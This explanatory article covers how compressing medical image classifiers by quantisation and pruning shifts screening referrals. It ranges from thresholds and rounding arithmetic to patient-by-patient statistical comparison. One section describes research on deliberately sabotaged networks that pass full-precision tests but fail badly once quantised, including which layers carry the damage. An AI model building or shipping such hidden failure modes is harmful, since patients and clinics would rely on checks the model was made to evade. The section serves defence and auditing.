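# How compressing medical image classifiers changes their screening results, overall and across patient groups

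## Screening classifiers and why they are compressed

A medical image classifier is a program, now usually a deep neural network, that takes an image such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina and returns a score for the presence of a disease. Health services can use classifiers in screening, which the UK government describes in *The pros and cons of screening* as the search, among apparently healthy people, for those who may have an increased chance of a disease.

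Modern networks hold millions of numbers and often need billions of multiplications for each image, so engineers often make a version that needs less memory or computation before installing one in a clinic. They can store the numbers at lower precision (quantisation), set some of them to zero (pruning), or do both. The original model is the classifier as its developers trained it, and the compressed model is the reduced version.

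The original and compressed classifiers usually agree on most patients and often have nearly the same overall accuracy. When they disagree, the changed result can mean a missed disease or an unnecessary biopsy. Compression can also reduce accuracy more for rare diseases or small patient groups than for others.

### From an image to a referral

Tuberculosis screening is a convenient example because there are few steps between image and referral. Scott et al. (2025) describe software that applies a deep neural network to a chest X-ray and produces an abnormality score from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1. Whoever runs the programme chooses a threshold, and a score above it classifies the image as positive and the person as being at greater risk of tuberculosis. *Threshold Score Selection*, a Stop TB Partnership training module, describes the threshold as the value that turns a continuous score into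 a two-way classification.

People choose the threshold applied to the network's output, and they may choose it locally. In *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (2026), Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues developed a way to set it within a project in Tondo, Manila, that looked for tuberculosis among people aged 15 and over and referred some of them for sputum collection. A clinic that switches to a compressed model will keep the threshold chosen from the original model's scores unless somebody changes it.

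Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 people, of whom 20 have the disease. The numbers are invented, but a screening programme could plausibly produce them.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold (referred) | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Score at or below the threshold (not referred) | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of screened people who have the disease, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the classifier flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, here 882 of 980, also 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease. Here it is 18 of 116, or about 16%, so most flagged people do not have the disease even though sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

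The positive predictive value is low because the prevalence is low. In a clinic where 100 of every 1,000 people have the disease, the same classifier flags 90 of them and 90 of the 900 others, for a positive predictive value of 50%. Two studies can therefore report very different positive predictive values for the same model, so comparing an original with a compressed model only makes sense on the same patients.

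Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. If the programme lowers it until the classifier catches 19 of the 20 cases, and specificity falls to 80%, false alarms rise from 98 to 196. The programme then detects one more case, but 98 more healthy people have a follow-up test.

Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on the threshold, and they mostly use the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. The table contains 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.95 means the person with the disease has the higher score in 18,620 of them (a tie counts as half).

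The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which is a serious limitation when deciding whether to replace one model with another. If compression lowered every patient's score by exactly 5 points out of 100, the order and the AUC would stay the same. But with the same threshold, every patient whose original score was less than 5 points above it would no longer be referred.

### What each error costs

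WHO's *When is screening for cancer the right course of action* (2022) states that no threshold removes both false negatives and false positives. PHE Screening's *Making Sense of Screening* (2015), a post from England's public health agency about a guide for the public, explains that a false negative can falsely reassure people who have the disease, while a false positive can bring anxiety, further tests and treatment to people who do not.

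The first of these errors, a missed case, is worse in screening than in ordinary care. A patient who sees a doctor about a cough still has the cough after the software misses the disease, and the doctor may look again. Someone who comes for screening feels well, and after a negative result they go home until the next round, if there is one. A false alarm is usually discovered at the follow-up test, but false alarms are far more common (98 against 2 in the table), and each one takes up an appointment that a sick person might have needed. How many false alarms are worth one extra detected case depends on the disease, how much early treatment helps and how many follow-up tests the service can carry out.

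Overall accuracy ignores all of this, because it counts every error as equal. In the table it is 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Now suppose that a compressed model misses 4 of the 20 cases instead of 2 and raises 96 false alarms instead of 98. Its accuracy is still 90%. Its sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%, and twice as many sick people go home reassured. (A program that referred nobody at all would have an accuracy of 98%.)

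### Weights, internal signals and two ways to shrink a network

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions, arranged in layers. Training sets the numbers the network multiplies by, called weights, which then stay the same for every patient. The internal signals, or activations, are the results each layer passes to the next, and the computer recalculates them for each image.

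Developers normally train classifiers with 32-bit floating-point numbers, or FP32. *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025) compares this format with the most common smaller one, the 8-bit integer, or INT8. An FP32 number takes up 4 bytes and can range from about 10<sup>−38</sup> to 10<sup>38</sup>, typically a far wider range than a trained network needs. An INT8 number takes up 1 byte and has only 256 possible values. Quantisation replaces each FP32 number with the nearest of a limited set of evenly spaced levels.

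Each rounding error is small. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, then 256 evenly spaced levels are about 0.008 apart, and rounding changes each weight by at most about 0.004. But a network adds up many rounded products in every layer. Most of the errors cancel, but some do not, so an image's final score comes out slightly higher or lower than before. *Low-bit Model Quantization* (2025), a survey of five years of methods, describes this loss of precision as a trade-off for faster arithmetic, and much of it covers ways to compensate. The shift does not change the result for a patient whose score was far from the threshold, but it may move a patient near the threshold to the other side. This change in result between the two models is called a flip.

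Pruning changes only the weights. A weight close to zero contributes little to the sum, so engineers set the smallest weights to exactly zero. *Sparsity* is the share of weights removed this way. *Rapid Convolutional Neural Networks for Gram-Stained Image Classification at Inference Time*, a study of classifiers for stained microscope images, used gradual pruning to remove low-impact weights by size. A zero takes up as much space as any other number unless the software stores the weights in a format that skips zeros. Nguyen and Hy (2026), in *Efficient Deep Learning for Medical Imaging*, warn that gains from sparsity appear only where the software that runs the network explicitly supports it, so a network with half its weights at zero can be as slow as before.

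### Why clinics want a smaller model

Memory is the easiest gain to calculate. ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network that researchers have often adapted to medical images, has 25,557,032 weights and similar trained values, according to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.quantization.resnet*, part of a widely used software library. At 4 bytes each that makes 102 million bytes, or about 100 MB. At 1 byte each it makes 25.6 million bytes, or about 25 MB. Published files bear this out: NVIDIA's *ResNet50 pretrained weights (PyTorch, AMP, ImageNet)* (2022) is a download of 97.74 MB, and the two 8-bit versions that PyTorch distributes come to 24.8 and 25.0 MB. (The file sizes look slightly smaller than the calculation because software often counts a megabyte as 1,048,576 bytes.)

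A difference of 75 MB is negligible on an office computer but matters more on a phone or a handheld scanner that runs many classifiers. The ultrasound company Clarius had 30 specialised AI models in its app by October 2026, up from 16 in December 2025, according to Imaging Technology News' *Clarius App Includes 30 Specialized Ultrasound AI Models* (2026). If each of 30 models were the size of ResNet-50, they would fill about 3 GB at 32 bits and less than 0.8 GB at 8 bits. Microcontrollers, the very small processors inside appliances and wearable sensors, often have just hundreds of kilobytes of on-chip memory, according to Abushahla and colleagues. Even the 25 MB version is around a hundred times too big for them, so a designer would have to start from a much smaller network.

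Compression can also make classifiers faster and reduce their energy use. Abushahla and colleagues report that an INT8 multiplication runs up to 7.5 times as fast as an FP32 one and uses about one twentieth of the energy. Whole networks gain less. *Large Models for Small Devices*, a 2026 survey, includes a hardware test of post-training quantisation (rounding a finished model without further training) on six image classifiers. INT8 cut the time per image by 67% on one of NVIDIA's small Jetson computers and by 55% on another, making the models roughly three times and a little over twice as fast. One explanation, from Nguyen and Hy, is that speed on small devices depends less on the amount of arithmetic than on how quickly the chip can fetch numbers from memory and how much it can do in parallel.

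Speed matters less in screening than the general literature on medical AI suggests. Nguyen and Hy's examples of settings where delays endanger patients are robot-assisted surgery, imaging during a procedure and bedside ultrasound, where a few hundred milliseconds can matter. A person being screened can wait several seconds for a result. Speed still matters when one cheap machine has to process a long queue of images, or when a mobile team wants the result before the person leaves.

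The stronger reason is the equipment on site. Many rural hospitals, and many facilities in low-income and middle-income countries, lack powerful graphics processors (GPUs), stable electricity or fast internet, as Nguyen and Hy point out. In *Impact of quantization on various CNN architectures for bone fracture detection* (2026), Krishnan and Sundaresan likewise say that computing and power requirements keep fracture classifiers out of such places. *MedPTQ*, which deals with outlining organs in 3D scans, is motivated by the same shortage of clinical hardware. PyTorch's ready-made 8-bit models run on ordinary processors but not yet on GPUs, so they suit clinics without a GPU and offer little to hospitals that have one. If compressed models go mainly to the clinics with the weakest equipment, patients at those clinics will bear most of any loss in accuracy.

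A model that fits on local hardware also lets a clinic keep its images on site. Nguyen and Hy cite studies in which researchers reconstructed faces from MRI scans and re-identified participants with accuracies of up to 83%. That figure does not apply to most screening images, since mammograms and chest X-rays do not show the face. Nguyen and Hy also cite the European and American data-protection laws, GDPR and HIPAA, neither of which forbids remote processing outright. But a clinic that processes its images locally has fewer legal conditions to meet, and it can keep screening when its internet connection fails.

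Manufacturers are also moving toward AI that runs on the imaging device itself. In December 2026, GE HealthCare announced that it intended to work with DeepHealth on such AI for X-ray devices (Imaging Technology News, *GE HealthCare, DeepHealth Expand Relationship in X-ray Imaging*, 2026). Models that run on a device are not necessarily compressed, but the device's hardware limits make compression attractive.

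### What studies of quantised medical models have examined

In the broadest survey of the evidence, *Quantization of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis*, published in January 2026, Rivera-Guzmán and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 studies that applied quantisation to medical images. They followed PRISMA, a set of guidelines for reporting how reviewers search for and select studies. For each study, they recorded the quantisation technique, the type of network, the kind of image, and the hardware and software on which the model ran. They used these variables to examine how quantisation affects speed, memory use and clinical deployment. The techniques included post-training quantisation, quantisation-aware training (further training that simulates the rounding) and schemes with very few bits per number.

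Most of the evidence came from similar set-ups. Researchers typically worked in PyTorch or TensorFlow, the two best-known neural network libraries, used INT8 or mixed precision (different formats in different parts of the network), and ran the models on GPUs or small local devices. The reviewers concluded that quantisation can bring models close to real-time speed and reduce their memory use. They also described the evidence as fragmented and the use cases as highly varied, so the review is a better guide to what people have tried than to how much accuracy a particular classifier will lose.

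The studies contain little about energy consumption and cost, although these are two of the main reasons to compress a model. They also contain little about connections with the systems hospitals use to store images and manage radiology work, managing a model over its lifetime, or regulatory traceability, meaning the records that let a regulator follow which version of a model produced which result. Traceability matters for compression because a compressed model is a new version.

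The review's abstract mentions no breakdown by age, sex or skin tone, either among the variables the reviewers compared or among the gaps they identified. Some of the 72 studies may still report results by patient group, but the abstract does not show whether compression affects all groups equally.

### The decision to be made

A clinic, manufacturer or screening programme in this position has a tested classifier, whose threshold is already set, and a smaller version that runs on the available equipment. The compressed model will repeat most of the original's mistakes, correct a few and add some new ones. Someone has to decide, using images of patients whose true diagnosis is known, whether the compressed model may replace the original.

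## Making the compressed model

Whoever compresses a classifier must choose how many bits to use, which layers to leave at full precision, which images to use for setting the quantization scales, and whether to retrain the network. These choices affect which patients the model refers, so test results apply only to the compressed version that was tested.

### Rounding a weight

Software usually rounds weights by a rule called symmetric quantisation. It needs one number for each group of weights, the step size, which for b bits is

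step = largest absolute weight / (2<sup>b−1</sup> − 1)

The software sets the step by dividing the largest absolute weight by 127 at 8 bits or by 7 at 4 bits. It then divides each weight by the step, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and stores that integer. Multiplying the integer by the step gives back an approximate weight.

For the weights 0.50, 0.031 and −0.20, the step is 0.50/127 (about 0.0039) at 8 bits and 0.50/7 (about 0.0714) at 4 bits.

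| Original weight | Integer at 8 bits | Weight after multiplying back | Integer at 4 bits | Weight after multiplying back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 127 | 0.5000 | 7 | 0.5000 |
| 0.031 | 8 | 0.0315 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.20 | −51 | −0.2008 | −3 | −0.2143 |

Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, which is 0.002 at 8 bits and 0.036 at 4 bits. Any weight closer to zero than half a step becomes zero, as 0.031 does at 4 bits. The largest weight sets the step size, so it stays unchanged, and one unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for all the others.

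Suppose these weights multiply internal signals of 1.0, 2.0 and 1.5. The original sum is 0.50 − 0.30 + 0.062 = 0.262. With the 8-bit weights it is 0.2618, and with the 4-bit weights it is 0.179, about a third too low.

The number of weights that share a step therefore matters. A layer of an image network contains many filters, each of which produces one output channel. Per-tensor quantisation uses a single step for the whole layer. If the layer's largest weight is 0.50, a filter whose weights all lie within ±0.02 can use only the integers from −5 to 5 at 8 bits, and all its weights become zero at 4 bits. Per-channel quantisation gives each filter its own step, which would be 0.02/127 for this filter at 8 bits, but requires storing one extra number per filter. Abushahla and colleagues describe it as the standard method for such filters.

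Many layers replace negative internal signals with zero, so a symmetric range would leave half the integers unused. Converters therefore spread the levels between the smallest and largest signal and add a zero point, the integer that stands for a real zero. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) reports that four converted files contained 8-bit weights with one step per output channel, 8-bit signals with one step and one zero point per tensor, and 32-bit integers for the constants that each layer adds to its sums.

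### When rounding changes a patient's result

Rounding a weight introduces the same error for every patient, but the model multiplies that error by signals that differ between patients, so the total error also differs.

Suppose the last layer adds up 300 products, each signal has a size of about 1, and the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly over half a step in either direction. The typical error of the sum (its standard deviation) is then the step times √(300/12), or five steps. With the steps from the example, that is 0.02 for 8-bit weights and 0.36 for 4-bit weights. If every rounding error had the largest possible size and the same sign, the total error would reach 0.59 even at 8 bits, but this practically never happens. A real network has dozens of layers and also rounds its signals, and an error in an early layer carries through the later ones.

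Most two-way classifiers turn the final sum z into a score with the formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). A patient with a score of 0.53 has z = 0.12. If the threshold is 0.50, an error of −0.02 in z does not change this patient's result, but an error of −0.36 lowers the score to 0.44 and cancels the referral. The same −0.36 error would lower a score of 0.95 only to 0.93.

Let S be the original score, S′ the compressed model's score and T the threshold. A patient flips if S > T and S′ ≤ T, or if S ≤ T and S′ > T. The score has to move towards the threshold by more than the distance between S and T, or by exactly that distance if the patient was originally referred (S > T). The number of flips therefore depends on both the size of the score changes and how many patients have scores near the threshold.

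Evidence for this comes from everyday photographs. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers with several widely used converters and compared each converted model's decisions with the original's on 7,854 images. These classifiers pick one of 1,000 classes, so the gap between the two most probable classes replaces the distance to a threshold. On ResNet-50 and the small vision transformer DeiT tiny, this gap separated images whose decisions flipped from the rest with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.97. For one INT8 version of DeiT tiny, 84% of the flips were among the 10% of images with the smallest gaps. Conversions that kept FP32 numbers throughout changed no decisions, so the rounding caused the flips.

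The pattern was weaker on two compact networks, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet. INT8 damaged them so badly that images with wide gaps flipped too.

### Setting the scale for internal signals

Because the signals change with every image, post-training quantisation sets their step in one of two ways. In dynamic quantisation, the software recalculates the signals' range for each new image. In static quantisation, an engineer runs a small sample of images through the original model, records the signals in each layer and uses their range to fix the steps. Static quantisation avoids the extra work per image, but a later signal outside the recorded range becomes the largest or smallest integer available, an error called clipping. The sample images don't need a diagnosis, which makes them fairly easy for a clinic to supply.

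The simplest way to set the range is to use the smallest and largest signals in the sample. A single extreme signal then makes the step larger for all the others. Other methods cut off a small percentage of extreme values or look for the range with the smallest average squared error. The choice can greatly affect accuracy at low precision. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Reliability of Post-training Quantization*, compressed a small network to 4 bits for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Average accuracy was 88.1% with the squared-error range and 79.6% with the smallest-to-largest range. For one class, accuracy was 88.8% with the squared-error range and 64.9% with the other.

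The choice of images used to set the ranges also matters. Rane built two INT8 versions of each network, using a separate draw of 256 range-setting images for each version. For the networks that kept their accuracy, the two versions disagreed on 1.6% to 4.2% of the test images, about as often as either disagreed with the original. A measured flip rate therefore applies only to one version, and repeating the conversion with other images changes which patients are affected.

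A larger sample only partly solves this. When Yuan and colleagues increased the sample from 1 image to 32, average accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, became much more stable, with the standard deviation falling from 0.38 to 0.06 points. Accuracy in single classes varied by one to three points even with 1,024 images. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by two points. When they filled half the sample with one class, average accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy in single classes changed noticeably, and the class with the extra images did not always become more accurate.

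By contrast, *Gradient-Based Post-Training Quantization* (2023) found that photographs from a different source worked nearly as well as the training images. Only white noise and handwritten digits caused large losses in accuracy, at 4 bits. This is compatible with the other work, because it concerns overall accuracy, while the problems found there were in single classes. Single classes matter in a screening programme because one of them is the disease.

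Some medical researchers already choose the sample to cover different kinds of examples. *Synthetic-to-Real Transfer Learning for Chromatin-Sensitive PWS Microscopy* (2025) describes 500 range-setting images for a microscopy network, with 167 from each imaging type. *Density-Aware Calibration for Resource-Efficient Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) concerns a model that answers questions about medical images. Its procedure takes examples from each question class in turn so that common classes cannot fill the sample. The 128 examples came from only 23 different images, so a sample can be less varied than its size suggests.

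None of these experiments varied the patients' ages, but age could plausibly matter. Younger women tend to have denser breasts, which look whiter on a mammogram. If all the range-setting images came from older women, the recorded ranges might be too narrow for younger women, and the software would clip signals from their images. A clinic can reduce this risk by drawing the range-setting images from its own scanners and from every age group it screens. It can also keep those patients out of the later test, and build a second version from a different set of images to see how much the results depend on the sample.

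### How many bits, and in which layers

The mildest option is 16-bit floating point, which halves the file size. *Quantized Machine Learning Models for Medical Imaging in Low-Resource Healthcare Settings* (2026) reports that a brain-tumour classifier's accuracy on 573 images went from 82.20% to 82.37% after this conversion, a difference of one image. No tumour type did worse on any measure.

INT8 is riskier, and results on everyday photographs are a poor guide to the loss on medical images. Rane's INT8 versions of ResNet-50 lost between 0.15 and 1.9 points of accuracy. Kotla and Gomez (2026), in *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, used the same type of network to classify masses and calcifications on mammograms as malignant or benign. Its accuracy, averaged over three training runs, fell from 73.0% to 66.5%. VGG-16 lost about two points. Wide ResNet-50 lost only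 one point of accuracy, but its AUC fell from 0.784 to 0.721, which means its scores were considerably worse at ranking malignant cases above benign ones. The reason for the larger loss than Rane's is unclear, because the networks performed modestly even before compression, had only 2,417 training images, and were tested with different software.

Compression tends to harm compact networks more, which is a problem because engineers design them for phones and other small devices. With the converters' standard settings, Rane's MobileNetV3 lost between 2.6 and 55 points, depending on the converter, and EfficientNet lost between 9 and 84. Careful tuning can give much better results. *CAT* (Zoljodi, Daneshtalab and Timofte, 2025) combined several correction methods and tested them on ImageNet at even lower precision, keeping the last layer at 8 bits throughout.

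| Network | Accuracy at 32 bits | At 4 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 71.0% | 69.2% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 75.1% | 58.1% |
| MobileNetV2 (compact) | 72.6% | 68.2% | 14.2% |

Engineers can also use mixed precision to keep only the sensitive layers at 8 bits. *Retention-Constrained Post-Training Quantization of Cellpose-SAM for Stem Cell Microscopy* (2026) tested this on a network that outlines cells, storing most weights at 4 bits and four layers, including the output layer, at 8 bits. This shrank the weights by a factor of 6.76, compared with 3.93 for 8 bits everywhere. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the network misses cells or makes false detections, changed by between −0.0012 and +0.0017, well within the allowed loss of 0.02. With 2-bit weights, the score fell by 0.84 and 0.91 on two of the three image sets.

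A rule of thumb may not identify the right layers to keep precise. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) studied a network that finds objects in photographs. The network lost 43% of its accuracy score at INT8, and leaving all 36 of its attention multiplications in floating point, a common recommendation for this type of network, recovered about 2% of that loss. It is safer to quantise one layer at a time, measure how far the scores move, and keep the layers that do the most damage precise. Some methods choose the number of bits to protect particular patient groups.

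### Training again, and pruning

During quantisation-aware training, the software rounds the weights and signals in each calculation and immediately scales them back to their original range. Training adjusts the weights by following the slope of the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it would give training no direction for adjusting the weights. The usual workaround, the straight-through estimator, treats the slope of rounding as 1 inside the permitted range and 0 outside it.

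Abushahla and colleagues suggest that training with rounding helps because it tends to end in a wide valley of the loss, where moving a weight slightly to the nearest level does little harm, whereas ordinary training may end in a narrow valley, where the same move raises the loss sharply. But training with rounding needs labelled training images, which a clinic that bought a finished classifier rarely has.

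Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights first. At a sparsity of one third, it would remove the weight 0.031 from the three in the example, and the sum would drop from 0.262 to 0.200. This error is far larger than the one from 8-bit rounding and slightly smaller than the one from 4-bit rounding. Without retraining, the other weights don't change to make up for the missing contribution.

When engineers retrain a model after deleting weights, they hold the deleted weights at zero and continue to train the rest, often in several rounds that each delete a few more. The remaining weights can then compensate, and accuracy usually recovers much better than without retraining. But retraining changes every remaining weight, so a patient's score may change for reasons that have little to do with the deleted ones. Quantisation-aware training has the same side effect. After either method, the model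 may make new mistakes on patients whose original scores were not close to the threshold.

### The file that runs on the device

Researchers often test quantisation by simulating it. They round each number and multiply it back to its original scale, as in quantisation-aware training, but the computer still calculates in FP32. This estimates the effect on accuracy without making the model smaller or faster.

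Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Quantization for 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, compared simulated and real INT8 versions of seven networks that outline organs and other structures in CT and MRI scans. They exported each network to a common file format and inserted rounding steps to simulate INT8, using unlabelled scans to set the ranges. They then used NVIDIA's TensorRT software to convert the simulated models into ones that calculate in INT8. The simulated models were no smaller or faster than the FP32 versions, while the converted ones were 2.42 to 3.85 times smaller and a little over twice as fast. Dice, a measure of overlap with the expert's outline that runs from 0 to 1, fell by at most 0.006.

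This is good evidence that real INT8 can work on medical scans. But Qu and colleagues compared the simulated and converted models only on size and speed, so their results don't show whether the two models would give the same answer for a given patient.

An INT8 model may give different answers on different chips and in simulation. An integer chip adds up the products of weights and signals exactly, then rescales the total to fit into 8 bits and rounds it. Manufacturers implement the rescaling and rounding differently, and a simulation does both in floating point. Shin ran one INT8 file of ResNet-50, with fixed quantization steps, on several processors and compared their answers for 1,000 photographs. Two processors that shared the same integer code agreed on all 1,000. Pairs with different code agreed on 958 to 965, while the FP32 versions agreed on every image.

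The device's software may also ignore the engineer's settings. When Shin sent an INT8 network to a Qualcomm chip, the chip's software discarded the supplied steps without giving an error message, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. Qualcomm's conversion tool brought it back to 73.5%. For the object-finding network, one repair recovered about 60% of the lost accuracy in simulation but only about 9% on the device, where only some layers used INT8. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) warns generally against comparing a simulated 4-bit result with one from integer code.

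The gap can also be small. *JOMP* (2026) reports that the simulated and integer versions of a video-coding network differed by only 0.3 percentage points in compression efficiency. The integer version also gave identical output on every device tested, probably because its designers specified the integer calculation themselves.

Mistakes can also happen when a program reads the model's output. In the microcontroller files, the output is an integer from −128 to 127, and the score is (integer + 128)/256. Rane points out that a program can read these integers as if they were scores. With a threshold of 0.10, that program would refer only patients whose integer is at least 1, which means a true score of at least 0.504. Patients with scores from 0.10 to 0.50 should be referred but would not be.

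Converting a model to INT8 does not always make it faster. Shin measured a 1.8-times speed-up on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, but a 1.76-times slowdown on a desktop Intel processor because the processor lacked an instruction for adding integer products. A clinic with older computers should check that the converted file runs faster on them, and should test accuracy using the same file on the same type of device.

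### Dynamic quantisation that fails on purpose

Frank and Ardis (2025), in *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization*, studied how badly a network that appears to work well in FP32 could fail after compression. They used an elaborate form of dynamic quantisation in which a small second network, the policy, sets the number of bits for each layer's signals, from 3 to 10, separately for each image. The total number of bits was fixed, so a policy could not cause failure by using low precision everywhere.

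They started with networks trained to recognise 37 breeds of cats and dogs and made two copies of each. They trained one copy and its policy to keep the original answers after quantisation, and the other copy and its policy to give wrong answers after quantisation while keeping its FP32 answers close to the original's.

ResNet-18 gave the clearest result. In FP32, the two copies scored 88.17% and 88.09%. After quantisation with equal bit budgets, the robust copy lost 0.22 points and the sabotaged copy lost 24.39. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 65 points for the bad cases, but the full results include a MobileNetV4 that fell by 77.9 points, from 81.06% to about 3%, roughly chance level. The sabotage had already lowered that copy's FP32 score by seven points, so an ordinary test might have raised suspicion.

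The failure occurred only when a sabotaged network was used with its matching policy. The ordinary ResNet-18 lost less than 0.4 points under the harmful policy, and the sabotaged one lost about one point under the robust policy. With randomly chosen bits, the sabotaged network fell to 82.5%.

To find which layers caused the damage, Frank and Ardis quantised them one at a time. The damage began about three quarters of the way through ResNet-18, in roughly the last tenth of RegNet, and in the early layers of MobileNetV4. Quantising just one of these critical layers caused a large loss. In two of the ResNet-18 layers, rounding raised the share of zero signals by 15 to 20 percentage points. Most signals there were small and a few were very large, so the large ones widened the step and the small ones became zero, as 0.031 did in the 4-bit example. Frank and Ardis suggest cutting off the extreme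 signals when setting the step, or leaving the critical layers at full precision.

The experiment shows that such networks can exist, but not how often they arise by accident. The ordinary network's small losses suggest that this is uncommon, at least for this design and these images. Sabotage is a more realistic worry for a clinic that gets a finished network from an outside supplier, since the ResNet-18 copy would have passed any accuracy test that used only the FP32 version.

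## Comparing the two models patient by patient

A clinic compares the two models by running both on the same images and recording whether each model would refer each patient. Most of the mistakes that spoil this comparison happen before any calculation.

The test has to run the converted file on the device the clinic will use, because a simulation can't reveal a faulty conversion. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) describes an extreme case, a network that finds rubbish in photographs. Its INT8 file was about a quarter of the size of the original (3.4 MB against 12.3 MB) but detected nothing. The network still calculated coordinates for all 8,400 candidate positions, but every class score was zero. The researchers did not find the cause.

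The threshold should be the one the clinic already uses, fixed before the test. If an analyst picks a new threshold after seeing the compressed model's scores on the test patients, that threshold will suit those patients better than future patients, and the model will look better than it is. The clinic may still reset the threshold later, using other images.

The diagnoses must not depend on the original model. If only the patients it referred had biopsies, a patient whose cancer it missed would count as healthy, and a correct flag from the compressed model would count as a false alarm. The comparison could then show cancers that only the original caught, but none that only the compressed model caught. Follow-up records help because missed cancers often come to light within the next few years.

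Each patient should also count only once. *Operating critical machine learning models in resource constrained regimes* (Selvan, Schön and Dam, 2023) used a mammogram collection with 11,856 images from 3,199 people. Errors on two images of the same breast tend to occur together, so treating images as separate patients makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The clinic should apply its normal rule, such as referring a woman if any of her images scores above the threshold, and then compare the two models using one result per woman.

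### Counting the flips

Suppose 10,000 people come for screening and 80 have cancer. The original model finds 68 of the 80, a sensitivity of 85%, and raises 992 false alarms among the 9,920 healthy people. The compressed model misses six of those 68 cancers and finds two that the original missed. It also avoids 150 of the original's false alarms and raises 150 new ones.

| | Both refer | Only the original refers | Only the compressed model refers | Neither refers | Total |
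|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has cancer | 62 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
| Healthy | 842 | 150 | 150 | 8,778 | 9,920 |

The compressed model finds 64 cancers, so sensitivity falls from 85% to 80%. Specificity stays at 90%. Overall accuracy falls only from 89.96% to 89.92%, so a table rounded to whole percentages would show 90% for both models.

The two middle columns contain the 308 flips, about 3% of everyone screened, although the number of correct results changed by only four. The flip rate is higher among people with cancer (8 of 80, or 10%) than among those without it. That is plausible in practice if many cancers are subtle and score close to the threshold.

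### Could the loss be chance?

Eight flips are not many, even though six were losses and only two were gains. The usual way to judge them is a test that Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) explains that only the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to tell the models apart.

The exact version of the test treats each flip as a coin toss. If compression were equally likely to lose a cancer as to gain one, the chance of six or more losses in eight flips would be

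(28 + 8 + 1) / 2<sup>8</sup> = 37/256 = 0.145

where 28, 8 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get six, seven and eight losses. Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives p = 0.29. (A common shortcut based on the chi-squared distribution gives 0.16 for the same counts unless the analyst adds a correction, so the exact version is safer when flips are few.)

So a split at least this uneven would turn up in 29% of such tests even if compression did no net harm. The result is compatible with no real change, but also with a serious one. With eight flips, even a seven-to-one split gives p = 0.07, so only eight to nothing falls below the conventional limit of 0.05. If three in every four flips among cancer patients really were losses, the chance that all eight were losses would be 0.75<sup>8</sup>, or 10%, so the test would miss the problem nine times out of ten.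 With five times as many cancers and the same proportions, there would be 30 losses and 10 gains, and p would be 0.002.

Patients with and without cancer need separate statistical tests. Pooling all 308 flips gives 156 correct results lost and 152 gained, with p at about 0.86, because the healthy patients' results outweigh those of the patients with cancer. *Statistical validation of a deep learning algorithm for dental anomaly detection* (2024), which compares a clinician's reading of dental X-rays with and without the algorithm's help, tests sensitivity and specificity separately, using gains and losses in matched pairs. The researchers aimed to prove a rise in sensitivity but accepted no significant change in specificity. Finding no significant change would be too weak a standard for a compressed model, since a study with few enough patients will almost always meet it.

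Very large tests have the opposite problem, because even a tiny loss can be statistically significant. *A TinyMLOps Pipeline for Coarse-Grained Plant Disease Classification in Precision Agriculture* applies McNemar's test to five small networks that sort photographs into healthy leaves, unhealthy leaves and no leaves. The researchers converted each network to INT8 30 times, drawing new range-setting images each time, and compared it with the original on about 15,100 photographs. On average, the largest network lost 34 correct answers and gained 18. Its accuracy fell by only 0.11 points, yet the difference was statistically significant in 25 of the 30 conversions. The smallest network lost 327 and gained 204, so 3.5% of the photographs flipped while accuracy fell by 0.8 points. A p-value depends on how many photographs flip and how lopsided the flips are, and it doesn't measure whether the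 loss matters.

### Setting a margin in advance

A clinic that wants to replace its classifier with a compressed version needs evidence that any loss is small, and failing to detect a loss is not enough. The clinic usually sets a non-inferiority margin before the test, which is the largest loss it would accept, such as three percentage points of sensitivity. After the test, the analyst calculates a range of plausible values for the true loss, and the compressed model passes only if the whole range lies below the margin.

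For paired results, the loss is (lost − gained)/N, where N is the number of people with cancer, and its standard error is approximately

√(lost + gained − (lost − gained)²/N) / N

With 6 losses and 2 gains among 80 cancers, the estimated loss is 5 points, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The upper end of the range is 1.645 standard errors above the estimate, or 10.7 points, and we can be 95% confident that the true loss is smaller than that. (Clinical trials often use the stricter factor of 1.96.) The formula is rough with so few flips, but 10.7 points is far above a three-point margin, so the compressed model fails the margin even though McNemar's test found no significant difference.

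Testing both models on the same patients makes this range much narrower. If the original model had a sensitivity of 85% on one set of 80 cancers and the compressed model had 80% on a different set of 80, the standard error of the difference would be 6.0 points instead of 3.5.

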